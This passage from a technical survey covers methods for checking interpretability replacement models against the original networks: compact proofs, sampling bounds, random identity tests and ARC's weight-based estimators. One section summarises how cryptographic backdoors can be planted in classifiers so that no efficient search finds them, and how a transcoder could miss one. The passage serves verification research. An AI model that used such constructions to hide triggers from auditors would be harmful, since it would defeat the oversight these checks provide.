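Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Each transformer has one attention layer with a single head, and no MLP or normalization. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

All 151 work in much the same way:

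- The head attends more to larger numbers. Its attention weight grows about 3.4-fold with each step up, almost regardless of which number comes last (the position where the model makes its prediction).
- The head copies what it attends to. Attending to 47 raises the score of the answer 47 more than that of any other answer. This holds for all but about the seven smallest numbers.
- Little else matters. Deleting the effect of position on attention left the average accuracy practically unchanged, and the *direct path*, by which the last number influences the output without passing through the head, contributes very little.

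For the input 12, 47, 30, 45, the head gives 47 about 12 times as much attention as 45 and almost none to the other two, so the answer is 47.

### Three proofs of the same accuracy

Each of these facts allows C to skip some of the cases. The results, averaged over the 151 models, are as follows:

| Proof | What C checks | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every input | 0.9992 | about 2⁴⁷ |
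| Cubic | Combinations of three numbers | 0.953 | about 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | Combinations of two numbers | 0.702 | about 2²¹ |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. If order didn't matter, mixing 12 and 30 in the earlier input 12, 47, 30, 45 couldn't be more harmful than having two 12s or two 30s, whichever is worse. So if the network is right on both of those inputs, it is also right on the mixture. C therefore only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, which is at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations. Since order does matter slightly, C assumes the most harmful order. The proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower.

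The sub-cubic proof also eliminates the third number. If the head attended only to the largest number, the right answer would typically lead by at least 7 points. Copying from a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by around 43 points, but this effect shrinks as the smaller number receives less attention. For a number one step below the largest, the effect is still about 13 points, which is enough to overturn the lead. For a number three steps below, it is only about 1. If all the smaller numbers are far enough below the largest, it therefore hardly matters which ones are present, and C can use the worst case for all of them at once. That leaves the 64² pairs of largest and last numbers, along with a count of how often the largest occurs. If a smaller number is too close to the largest, C counts the input as an error, although the real network nearly always gets it right.

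Even the 70% depends on adding worst cases carefully. Suppose C must compute the minimum of (y + 0.1x) + (0.1z − y), where y runs from 0 to 10 and x and z from 0 to 1. The true minimum is 0. If C minimises the two brackets separately, it gets −10, because it uses y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second. Interval bounds on neural networks have the same weakness. The remedy is to take the first bracket's average over x, which is y + 0.05, subtract it from the first bracket and add it to the second. The y then cancels in each bracket, and the separate minima add up to 0. Without this step, the certified accuracy falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

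The savings in computation grow with the size of the task. For finding the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof certifies an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

### Errors that look like noise

To shorten the proof further, C has to avoid some of the matrix multiplications. The head's attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and one simple pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", dominates the result. Gross and colleagues subtract this pattern and the next strongest ones, which leaves a remainder that looks like random noise.

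In the model they examine most closely, the noise changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. Each step up in the numbers adds about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is harmless. Computing the 1.85 requires multiplying out all four matrices, though, which is the work C is trying to avoid. Cheaper methods give much larger limits:

| How C limits the noise | Limit | Equivalent steps between numbers |
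|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out part of the product, assume the worst for the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factors of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The numbers 0 and 63 are only 63 steps apart, so the last method can't rule out noise making the head prefer any number to any other. Noise could do this only if the errors in each matrix lined up with those in the next. They don't line up, but Gross and colleagues know of no quick way to prove it.

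The choice of method can determine whether a proof is useful. For networks with a true accuracy of 99.9%, simplifying the direct path and carefully bounding the resulting error gave a certified accuracy of 63.3%, while using only the largest stretching factors gave 0.00034%. The latter corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, presumably ones such as 20, 20, 20, 20, where the head can't attend to a wrong number.

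Gross and colleagues call this problem *compounding structureless errors*. The errors are structureless because the interpretation reveals no pattern in them, and they compound because the proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. Four matrices in a single attention head can turn a limit of 1.85 into one of 2,732, so the problem will probably be far worse in a model with dozens of layers. The layer-by-layer bounds on replacement models fail for much the same reason. The team suspects that there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why such errors stay small. They suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst one, an idea developed at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project.

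### Do better interpretations give tighter bounds?

If the unexplained parts make the bound looser, an interpretation that matches the network's internal steps more closely should give a tighter one. Gross and colleagues tested this on proofs that treat attention as a single pattern. For each model, they measured how many times stronger the main pattern was than the next strongest, a ratio that averaged about 620. Bounds tended to be tighter for models with a higher ratio. The trend was clearest for one group of proofs, where the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. This supports the idea reasonably well, but other differences between the models evidently matter too.

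This comparison holds the type of proof fixed. Across types, the relationship is reversed, and proofs that use more of the interpretation are shorter but have looser bounds. Each simplification saves work but ignores some detail of the real network. A low bound therefore doesn't show that an interpretation is poor unless another interpretation gives a better bound with a proof of the same length.

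### Modular addition and the problem of the MLP

The networks in these experiments have no MLP layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a transformer with a 512-neuron MLP that adds numbers on a 59-hour clock, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described what this kind of MLP computes by running it on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues found out how it does so. The neurons approximate an integral, taken over φ from −π to π:

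∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer, a + b. Each neuron corresponds to one value of φ and contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve.

This leads to a short proof. Apart from a linear part that is easy to handle separately, the curve's slope never exceeds 2 for any a, b and c. The bound on each rectangle's error therefore depends only on how far the rectangle extends from the neuron's own φ. One pass over the neurons gives a bound for all 3,481 input pairs. The bounds are 0.48 to 0.70 times the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency k, while the true errors are 0.03 to 0.05 times that size.

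Yip and colleagues count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous, but they also mention a naive bound of 0.85, which is a stricter comparison. Their bound exceeds the true error because some rectangles are too large and their neighbours too small. These errors mostly cancel in practice, but the proof adds up their sizes without letting them cancel. The result concerns only the MLP's output and doesn't certify how often the network gives the right answer.

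### Group operations and an idealised model

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival interpretations of networks that combine permutations. The input is two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the correct output is the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier groups of researchers had published conflicting accounts of how such networks work.

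The verifier takes the weights and an interpretation, and proceeds in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised model that follows the interpretation exactly.
2. For each pair of permutations, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised model.
3. It bounds how much smaller that lead could be in the real network.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

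The real network must also be right on those pairs. The idealised model is so symmetrical that one run gives its lead on all 14,400 pairs. A false interpretation may lower the bound but can't make it incorrect, as with the hints in verified compilers.

With their own interpretation, Wu and colleagues certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in 0.75 seconds instead of the 2.2 seconds that brute force takes. For roughly half of the networks, the bound was close to zero, and on inspection many of these didn't fit the interpretation. With one of the earlier interpretations, the bound was 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation, because they had to turn an informal explanation into a proof and may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

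This method comes closest to an equivalence check. The idealised model acts as a replacement model, although the verifier constructs it from the original's weights instead of training it. Step 3 bounds the difference between the two models. Because there are only 14,400 inputs, the verifier can use a separate bound for each one, whereas a δ-equivalence check uses one δ for a whole region.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and accuracy, and consider compact proofs a promising approach. (Jaburi also worked on the permutation networks.)

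### A small language model

In all these cases, someone had to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes this as the main bottleneck and proposes a general method based on a *crosscoder*, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. Given a crosscoder trained on a model, the method could in principle derive a proof automatically.

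The test case is TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The recipe adds up errors from layer to layer with the same formula as for a stack of transcoders. To save compute when calculating the error that an MLP layer adds, the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature affected it, and counts the influence of all other features as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total influence on average, so the error is large.

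Penalizing the weaker features' influence during training raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no drop in reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with a reconstruction loss about 20% higher. In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron then preserved 63% of the crosscoder's benefit to the model's predictions, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

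Even so, the bounds for the complete model are vacuous. The paper describes the bounds within a single MLP layer as non-vacuous, but supports this with the average share of the strongest feature rather than a certified accuracy. It does not fully treat attention or normalization.

AI systems could probably take over much of the work of writing such proofs. They would still need to find a reason why the errors don't compound, and there may not be a short one.

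Two other papers from 2026 give guarantees about interpretability findings rather than task performance. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does this for automatically discovered circuits. Zhang and colleagues, who certified which token an attention head favours, can also bound how much of its attention goes to a chosen set of tokens and how widely the attention is spread.

### The need for a task specification

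A compact proof certifies how well the original network performs a specified task on a specified distribution of inputs. In the version that Gross and colleagues use, it makes no claim that a separate replacement model equals the network. It also covers every possible input, whereas the certified bounds for transcoders apply only to a small region around recorded activations. (Gross and colleagues do reason about exact real numbers while C runs in floating-point arithmetic, and they leave that gap to future work.)

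With an accuracy bound of 95.3%, the network could still be wrong on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so the bound can't rule out a rare but dangerous mistake. A δ bound, by contrast, holds for every input in its region.

The task also needs a formal specification. "Output the largest number" defines the right answer for every input, as does the multiplication table for permutations. Nobody has a comparable rule for the right continuation of an arbitrary text, or a formula for the distribution of texts that people write. One substitute is the prediction loss on a fixed collection of text, which the crosscoder recipe is meant to bound. But running the model once on that collection gives the exact loss, so a proof would only save computing time, and it would not apply to any other text.

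Narrower properties of language are easier to specify. For example, a researcher could try to prove that a model always closes a bracket it has opened, for all texts up to a certain length. An equivalence check does not need such a specification, because the original network defines the correct output, as a source program does for its compiled version. The check would show only that the replacement agrees with the original, even where the original is wrong.

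## Probabilistic guarantees from sampling, random identity tests and weight-based estimates

Proving that two networks agree on every input is often impossible in practice, but showing that they rarely disagree is much easier. It only requires running both networks on random inputs, however large the networks are. The result's usefulness depends mostly on where the remaining disagreements could be.

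### What agreement on a sample guarantees

Suppose that a network and its replacement disagree on a fraction r of all inputs. "Disagree" might mean that their top tokens differ, or that some output differs by more than δ. A random input shows agreement with probability 1 − r, so n independent random inputs all show agreement with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ e^(−rn)

If the disagreement rate r is above 3/n, the probability that n samples show no disagreement is below e⁻³, or about 5%. After n samples without a disagreement, a tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that r is at most about 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one test in 20 would show no disagreement. Replacing the 3 with 14 raises the confidence to 99.9999%, so the same bound on r needs fewer than five times as many samples.

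| Samples, all in agreement | Bound on the disagreement rate | Disagreements still possible in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000003% | 3 |

Even a perfect score on 50 prompts, the size of the sets in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory*, would be weak evidence of equivalence. A million samples that all agree are much stronger evidence, but they still allow about 3,000 disagreements in a billion queries, and the bound doesn't limit how bad each disagreement is.

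Current replacement models disagree with their originals far too often for this rule to apply, but sampling can still estimate the disagreement rate. With 10,000 prompts, the margin of error is about one percentage point.

Both kinds of result depend on three assumptions:

- *The test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.* If some inputs are up to 1,000 times as common in use as they were in the test, the disagreement rate can also be up to 1,000 times as high. After a million agreeing samples, the bound would then be 0.3%.
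- *The samples are independent of each other and of the replacement model.* A million tokens from 1,000 documents are worth much less than a million tokens from separate documents. Repeated attempts are also a problem. If a developer tests 20 replacement models that each disagree with the original at a rate of 3/n, one of them will probably pass by luck. Testing that one again on new samples would solve this.
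- *Nobody is looking for disagreements.* The bound is about inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker who knows one bad input can send it every time.

### Random tests that nearly prove equality

If the two functions are polynomials, one random test can be more informative than a million ordinary samples. For example, (x + y)² and x² + y² differ by 2xy, which is zero only if x or y is zero. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 6 and arithmetic is modulo 7, so that results wrap around to 0 after 6, only 13 of the 49 possible pairs contain a zero. A random pair therefore reveals the difference 73% of the time. With a large prime instead of 7, almost every pair does.

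The numbers modulo a prime form a *finite field*, in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) are all exact. The *Schwartz-Zippel lemma* generalises the example. If a polynomial of degree d is not identically zero, it equals zero on at most a fraction

d / (number of elements in the field)

of all inputs. For one variable, this is the familiar fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, and the proof for several variables adds them one at a time. To compare two polynomials, the tester applies the lemma to their difference. For degree 10 and a field of about 2³¹ elements, two different polynomials give the same result on a random input with a probability of at most 10/2³¹, which is less than 5 in a billion. A second test reduces this to about 2 in 10¹⁷.

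Ordinary sampling can't distinguish a disagreement rate of zero from a very small one. This problem doesn't arise for low-degree polynomials over a large field, because two such polynomials either agree everywhere or disagree almost everywhere. Agreement at a single randomly chosen point is therefore strong evidence that they agree everywhere.

*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to check programs that run neural networks on graphics processors. It searches for faster programs that compute the same result, and found some that run 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as those from existing systems. The search considers many candidates, so each check must be quick. Mirage runs the original program and the candidate on the same random finite-field inputs and compares their outputs.

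Attention requires exponentials, which are not polynomials. Mirage replaces eˣ with ωˣ, where ω is a random number whose 113th power is 1 modulo 227. This preserves the rule that eˣ · eʸ = eˣ⁺ʸ. Since the powers of ω repeat every 113 steps, exponents only matter modulo 113, while everything outside an exponent is modulo 227. Mirage therefore computes each value modulo both numbers. The result of an exponential exists only modulo 227, so it can't be used in another exponent. This limits the method to programs that combine operations like matrix multiplication and division with at most one exponential on any path from input to output.

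Exponentials also weaken the guarantee. If the difference between two programs contains k exponential terms, the theorem behind Mirage bounds the probability that a wrong candidate passes a single test at about 1 − 1/k. For k = 100, reducing this bound to one in a million would take about 1,400 tests, but Mirage runs only one per candidate. Its fields are also too small for the theorem, which requires the smaller prime to exceed k⁴ times the highest degree. With 113 as the smaller prime, k can be at most 3. The search therefore has no formal guarantee, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They have not seen a wrong candidate pass, and they plan to add a rigorous check of the final program.

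### A unit that almost never fires

Mirage's random tests don't support ReLU units. The output of a ReLU unit depends on whether its input is positive, and a finite field has no positive or negative numbers. Modulo 7, for example, 6 and −1 are the same.

A more basic problem is that two ReLU networks can agree almost everywhere without being equal. Suppose two networks take 40 binary inputs and are identical except that one has an extra unit:

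h(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₀ − 39)

A network with 40 binary inputs can contain a unit that outputs 1 if all the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. With a large enough output weight, this unit can change the network's result by any amount. Only one of the 2⁴⁰ possible input combinations (about 1.1 trillion) activates it, so a million random samples have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of including that combination. For a 95% chance, a tester would need about 3.3 trillion samples. Other weights and offsets would make the unit respond to any other single combination instead.

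The polynomial x₁ · x₂ · … · x₄₀ equals the zero polynomial on every binary input except the one where all variables are 1. A random identity test can still almost always tell them apart by drawing the variables from a large field, where their product is rarely zero. If the test used only 0 and 1, the Schwartz-Zippel bound on the probability of missing the difference would be 40/2 = 20, which is useless because it exceeds 1. The test works because it uses inputs outside the range that the program would receive in practice.

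Leaving that range doesn't work reliably for ReLU networks. It would expose h, because the unit is active for about half of all large real inputs. But three ReLU units can form a spike:

ReLU(z) − 2 · ReLU(z − 1) + ReLU(z − 2)

If z is the sum of the inputs minus 39, the spike equals h on binary inputs and is zero whenever the sum is below 39 or above 41. Random large inputs would almost always miss the spike.

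Anyone who inspects the weights can easily find h, and an SMT solver would quickly return the input that activates it. But a disagreement can be hidden much better than this.

### Disagreements that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of applications. But the company may have planted a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few minor details.

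One way to build a backdoor is with digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can feasibly sign messages, but anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. The company adds a component that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier behaves as before.

The theorem assumes the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of cryptography depends on this assumption. If it holds, no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find a single input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ, even if the algorithm has a complete description of the backdoored classifier.

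A checker that searches for counterexamples will therefore find none. A sound verifier would never declare the two classifiers equivalent, because they aren't, but a fast one couldn't produce a counterexample, so it would have to return "unknown". The company doesn't hide the signature component in this construction, so someone who studies the weights might notice it without being able to trigger it.

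Goldwasser and colleagues can also hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights, but only in special kinds of networks. Their main example has one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights that training never changes. The attacker draws these weights from a slightly different distribution and otherwise trains the network honestly. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even with access to the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a random ReLU network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. They call the result a proof of concept, because most practical networks adjust all their weights during training.

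Under these assumptions, no fast, sound verifier can usually prove, for honestly trained networks of this kind, that small changes to an input never alter the answer. If one could, it would distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, because a sound verifier can never prove this for a backdoored network, where it is false. The theorem shows that no efficient algorithm can make that distinction.

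For interpretability, the worrying case is an original model with a backdoor that its replacement lacks. Ordinary text would never contain the trigger, so training a transcoder on it would not push the transcoder to reproduce the backdoor. Random tests would almost certainly miss the difference, and a researcher who studied only the replacement would find no sign of the backdoor.

Both constructions require an attacker who controls the weights or the randomness used in training. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only choose the labels of poisoned training data can't hide a trigger this well.

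### Proofs for confident predictions

A proof of top-1 equivalence would rule out hidden triggers that change the top answer. For an imperfect copy, though, top-1 equivalence usually fails on some inputs, typically those where the original's two best answers are almost tied. Teuber and colleagues avoid these inputs by requiring agreement only where the original gives its top answer a probability of at least c. This probability is the network's confidence, which is unrelated to the 95% confidence of a sampling test. The resulting proof covers every input in the region.

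To use the condition, a verifier has to express it in terms of the network's scores. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities in proportion to their exponentials. If the top answer i has a probability of at least c, every other answer j has at most 1 − c, and therefore

scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ ≥ ln(c / (1 − c))

This is a linear condition, which verifiers handle well. It also shows how accurate a δ-equivalent copy must be, since δ has to be less than half the lead to guarantee the same choice:

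| Confidence c | Smallest possible lead | Same choice guaranteed if δ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| 0.9999999 | 16.1 | 8.06 |

A higher threshold makes the proof easier but excludes more inputs. In the particle-jet experiments, α,β-CROWN could prove agreement at some threshold for only ten of the networks. VeryDiff proved it at a lower threshold for seven of these and at the same threshold, 0.9999999, for the other three. Teuber and colleagues describe the guarantee at 0.9999999 as extremely limited.

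This method can handle regions larger than a tiny box around one example. For the particle jets, the boxes span a range measured in standard deviations of the data.

The linear condition would be much less selective for a language model. GPT-2 chooses between 50,257 tokens. If the top token's logit is 2.20 higher than every other, that token is nine times as likely as any other, but its probability could be as low as 9/(9 + 50,256), or about 0.02%. A proof for c = 0.9 would therefore have to cover many inputs for which GPT-2 gives its top token a very low probability.

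The confidence threshold also excludes difficult cases that may be important. For example, a proof for c = 0.8 could leave out all of the deliberately hard prompts on which Ameisen and colleagues measured 50% agreement. Users would need to know what share of real inputs the proof covers, which they could estimate by sampling.

### Explaining an average instead of sampling it

Sampling n inputs gives almost no information about events with probability far below 1/n, while a proof has to cover the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on a third option, calculating a network's average behaviour from its weights using *heuristic explanations*. These are deductive arguments that may rely on plausible but unproved assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent unless there is a known reason for them to be related.

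The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has a probability of

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

About three million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, while estimating the catastrophe rate directly would take about 10¹⁸. But multiplying the three estimates gives the catastrophe rate only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the product.

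ARC calls an estimator *mechanistic* if it deduces its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from samples. The term has no formal definition yet. As an example, suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as about 1. A mechanistic estimator would revise its estimate only for those 100 inputs and return 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because the samples alone give it no basis for a revision on the others. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the output is always 1.

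ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that mechanistic estimators can always do at least as well as sampling. For any network, there should be an explanation, not much longer than the list of weights, with which an estimator can match the accuracy of n random samples in the time it takes to run the network n times. The squared error should be at most

(variance of the network's output) / n

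An explanation could satisfy this by simply stating the right average. To prevent that, the full version of the principle requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The principle rests on the idea that a large deviation from the expected average must have a cause. If the cause is some structure in the network, the explanation can describe it. If the output depends on, say, 1,024 effectively random cases, the estimator can work through them itself. This argument is intuitive and doesn't prove the principle. ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, which may be as large and opaque as the network.

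Even if a good explanation exists, it may be infeasible to find. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in a network's random weights have a short explanation, the key, but no efficient algorithm can recover the key from the weights. ARC therefore also considers a version in which a second algorithm tracks training and builds the explanation as the network learns, using about as much compute as the training itself.

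ARC recently tested a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling, enough to make the sum of its squared errors over n = 1, 2, 3, … finite. With sampling, the squared error is proportional to 1/n, so this sum is infinite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report estimators that achieve a finite sum for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But the conjecture is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and the disproof. The original principle remains open because it only requires matching sampling.

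### Estimating a random network's output from its weights

In May 2026, ARC published an estimator that beats sampling for a simple class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) considers MLPs with independent random weights and Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate. The method estimates a given network's average output over all such inputs without running the network on any of them.

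For a single unit, the answer is a textbook formula. Let z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. This sum is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the average of ReLU(z) is

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

By comparison, an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

In the next layer, each unit receives a weighted sum of many ReLU outputs. These outputs aren't Gaussian, but in a wide layer their sum is nearly so, and a similar formula gives a good approximation. The estimator improves on it by tracking *cumulants*, a series of statistics that describe a distribution. The first are the means and the next are the variances and covariances. All higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the real distribution deviates from one. The algorithm works as follows:

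1. It starts with the cumulants of the input.
2. At each matrix multiplication, it calculates how the weights transform the cumulants.
3. At each layer of ReLU units, it approximates the new cumulants from the old ones.
4. At the end, it returns the estimated means of the outputs.

The user chooses the highest order K to track. A higher K requires more computation, but for a network of width w the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/wᴷ. In narrow networks, though, a higher K can make the estimate worse.

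Running one sample through the network takes about w² operations per layer, so n samples take about n · w². The best version of the algorithm achieves the same squared error with about n · w operations, a factor of w fewer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, provided that sampling would need at least about w² samples to reach the desired accuracy. They tested ReLU networks experimentally, using 17 billion samples per network to determine the true averages.

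At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) notes that the algorithm often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised it for the hardware.

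The advantage is greatest for rare events. The team tested this by estimating how often a unit's input exceeds a high threshold. With roughly the computation needed to sample 5,695 inputs, the algorithm's relative error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 2 in a million. On average, 5,695 samples would contain 0.01 such events, so a sampling estimate would nearly always be zero. The algorithm still outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million.

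An estimate can detect something that sampling misses, as with the unit that fires on one of 2⁴⁰ inputs. For random binary inputs, the sum x₁ + … + x₄₀ has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. Treating the sum as Gaussian gives an average output of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the unit, while the true average is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate is roughly 500 times too high, but it shows, without a search for the activating input, that the unit can fire.

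In June 2026, ARC launched a contest for better estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest begins with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own algorithm started to do worse than sampling (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

### From random networks to replacement models

The algorithm's accuracy guarantee is an average over random weights, so it doesn't apply to a trained network. In a random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the relevant information, but training can create relationships among many units at once that appear only in the higher-order cumulants the algorithm omits. A sampling bound still applies to a trained network because it requires no assumptions about the weights.

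ARC hopes to solve this with "advice", extra information about which higher-order effects the estimator should track, updated at every training step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a long-term plan in which researchers would monitor training for new structure, turn it into advice, use the improved estimator to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that probability. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the output weights are trained.

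These methods are still far from working on language models. ARC has also trained very small networks on algorithmic tasks and tried to understand them completely. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest one the researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They seriously tried to understand one with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

The same approach could in principle estimate the average gap between a network and its replacement. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues have done this for two tiny networks. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16 by repeatedly estimating the expected difference between them from their weights and adjusting the student to reduce it. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. Extending the method to trained language models and their replacements is an extrapolation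 from these results that nobody seems to have tested yet.

A small example shows what such an estimate would look like. In the earlier pair of networks,

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

g(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.9 · ReLU(−x − 0.1)

the largest difference for x between −1 and 1 was 0.19. If x instead follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ReLU(−x) is 0.399 and the average of ReLU(−x − 0.1) is 0.351. The average of f − g is therefore 0.399 − 0.9 × 0.351, or about 0.083. Since f is never smaller than g, this is also the average size of the gap. (In general, positive and negative differences could cancel, so it would be better to estimate the average squared difference.)

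A single MLP layer and its transcoder may be a more promising target than a whole trained network. Each has only one layer of nonlinear units, whose inputs are linear functions of the activation. If the activations were Gaussian, these inputs would be exactly Gaussian too, even with trained weights. The expected squared gap would then depend only on the inputs' means, variances and covariances. GPT-2's MLP layer has 3,072 neurons and its transcoder has 24,576 features, which makes about 380 million pairs of units, so the calculation would be large but feasible.

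Real activations aren't Gaussian. They depend on what people write, and no formula describes the distribution of that text. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues consider handling inputs available only as samples a major open problem. A Gaussian with the same means and covariances would approximate real activations crudely, especially in the tails, where rare disagreements occur.

Weight-based estimates would also add little when measuring the ordinary average gap, since running a million tokens through a transcoder takes little compute and uses real text. They would be useful mainly for disagreements too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. For these rare disagreements, however, a wrong assumption about independence or the shape of the distribution can change the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

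## Whether equal outputs show an equal mechanism

Two programs can add single digits correctly by different methods. One stores a table of all 100 sums, and the other starts at the first number and counts up by the second. They agree on every pair of single digits, so an equivalence checker would accept either as a replacement for the other. But a wrong entry in the table spoils only one sum, while a fault that makes the counting program skip the number 10 spoils all 45 sums of 10 or more. The counting program can also add numbers that the table doesn't cover, such as 12 and 5.

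Someone who compiles a program can usually ignore differences in its internal steps, and CompCert's theorem covers only observable behaviour. These differences matter to interpretability researchers, who want to know the internal steps. They may need to predict what an edit to the network will do, or find out whether the network works out an answer or recalls it.

Researchers nevertheless sometimes infer from equal outputs that two models work the same way. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* reports that a certain type of circuit is missing from the smallest model it studies. The paper rules out a poor transcoder as the explanation because the replacement model nearly always predicts the same token as the original. High agreement makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a transcoder can get the tokens right and still miss the circuit.

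### A transcoder that memorised one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example from Anthropic in which the correct mechanism is known. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two ReLU units per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most numbers in the training inputs are zero, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns almost exactly the original units. Olah then replaced 5% of the training data with copies of a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an additional feature that recognises p and outputs p:

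p · ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

The features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they no longer respond to p. The original network does not treat p specially, so the transcoder has memorised something that the original did not. Training favours this because the penalty for one active feature is smaller than the penalty for three. Olah found that the effect depends on the product of how often the input is repeated and how strongly training penalises active features.

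With λ = 1 and b = 2, the memorising feature gives exactly the right answer at p. If x₁ then falls to 0.9, the original returns (0.9, 1, 1) and the feature returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph would show each output depending on all three inputs, although each output of the original depends on only one.

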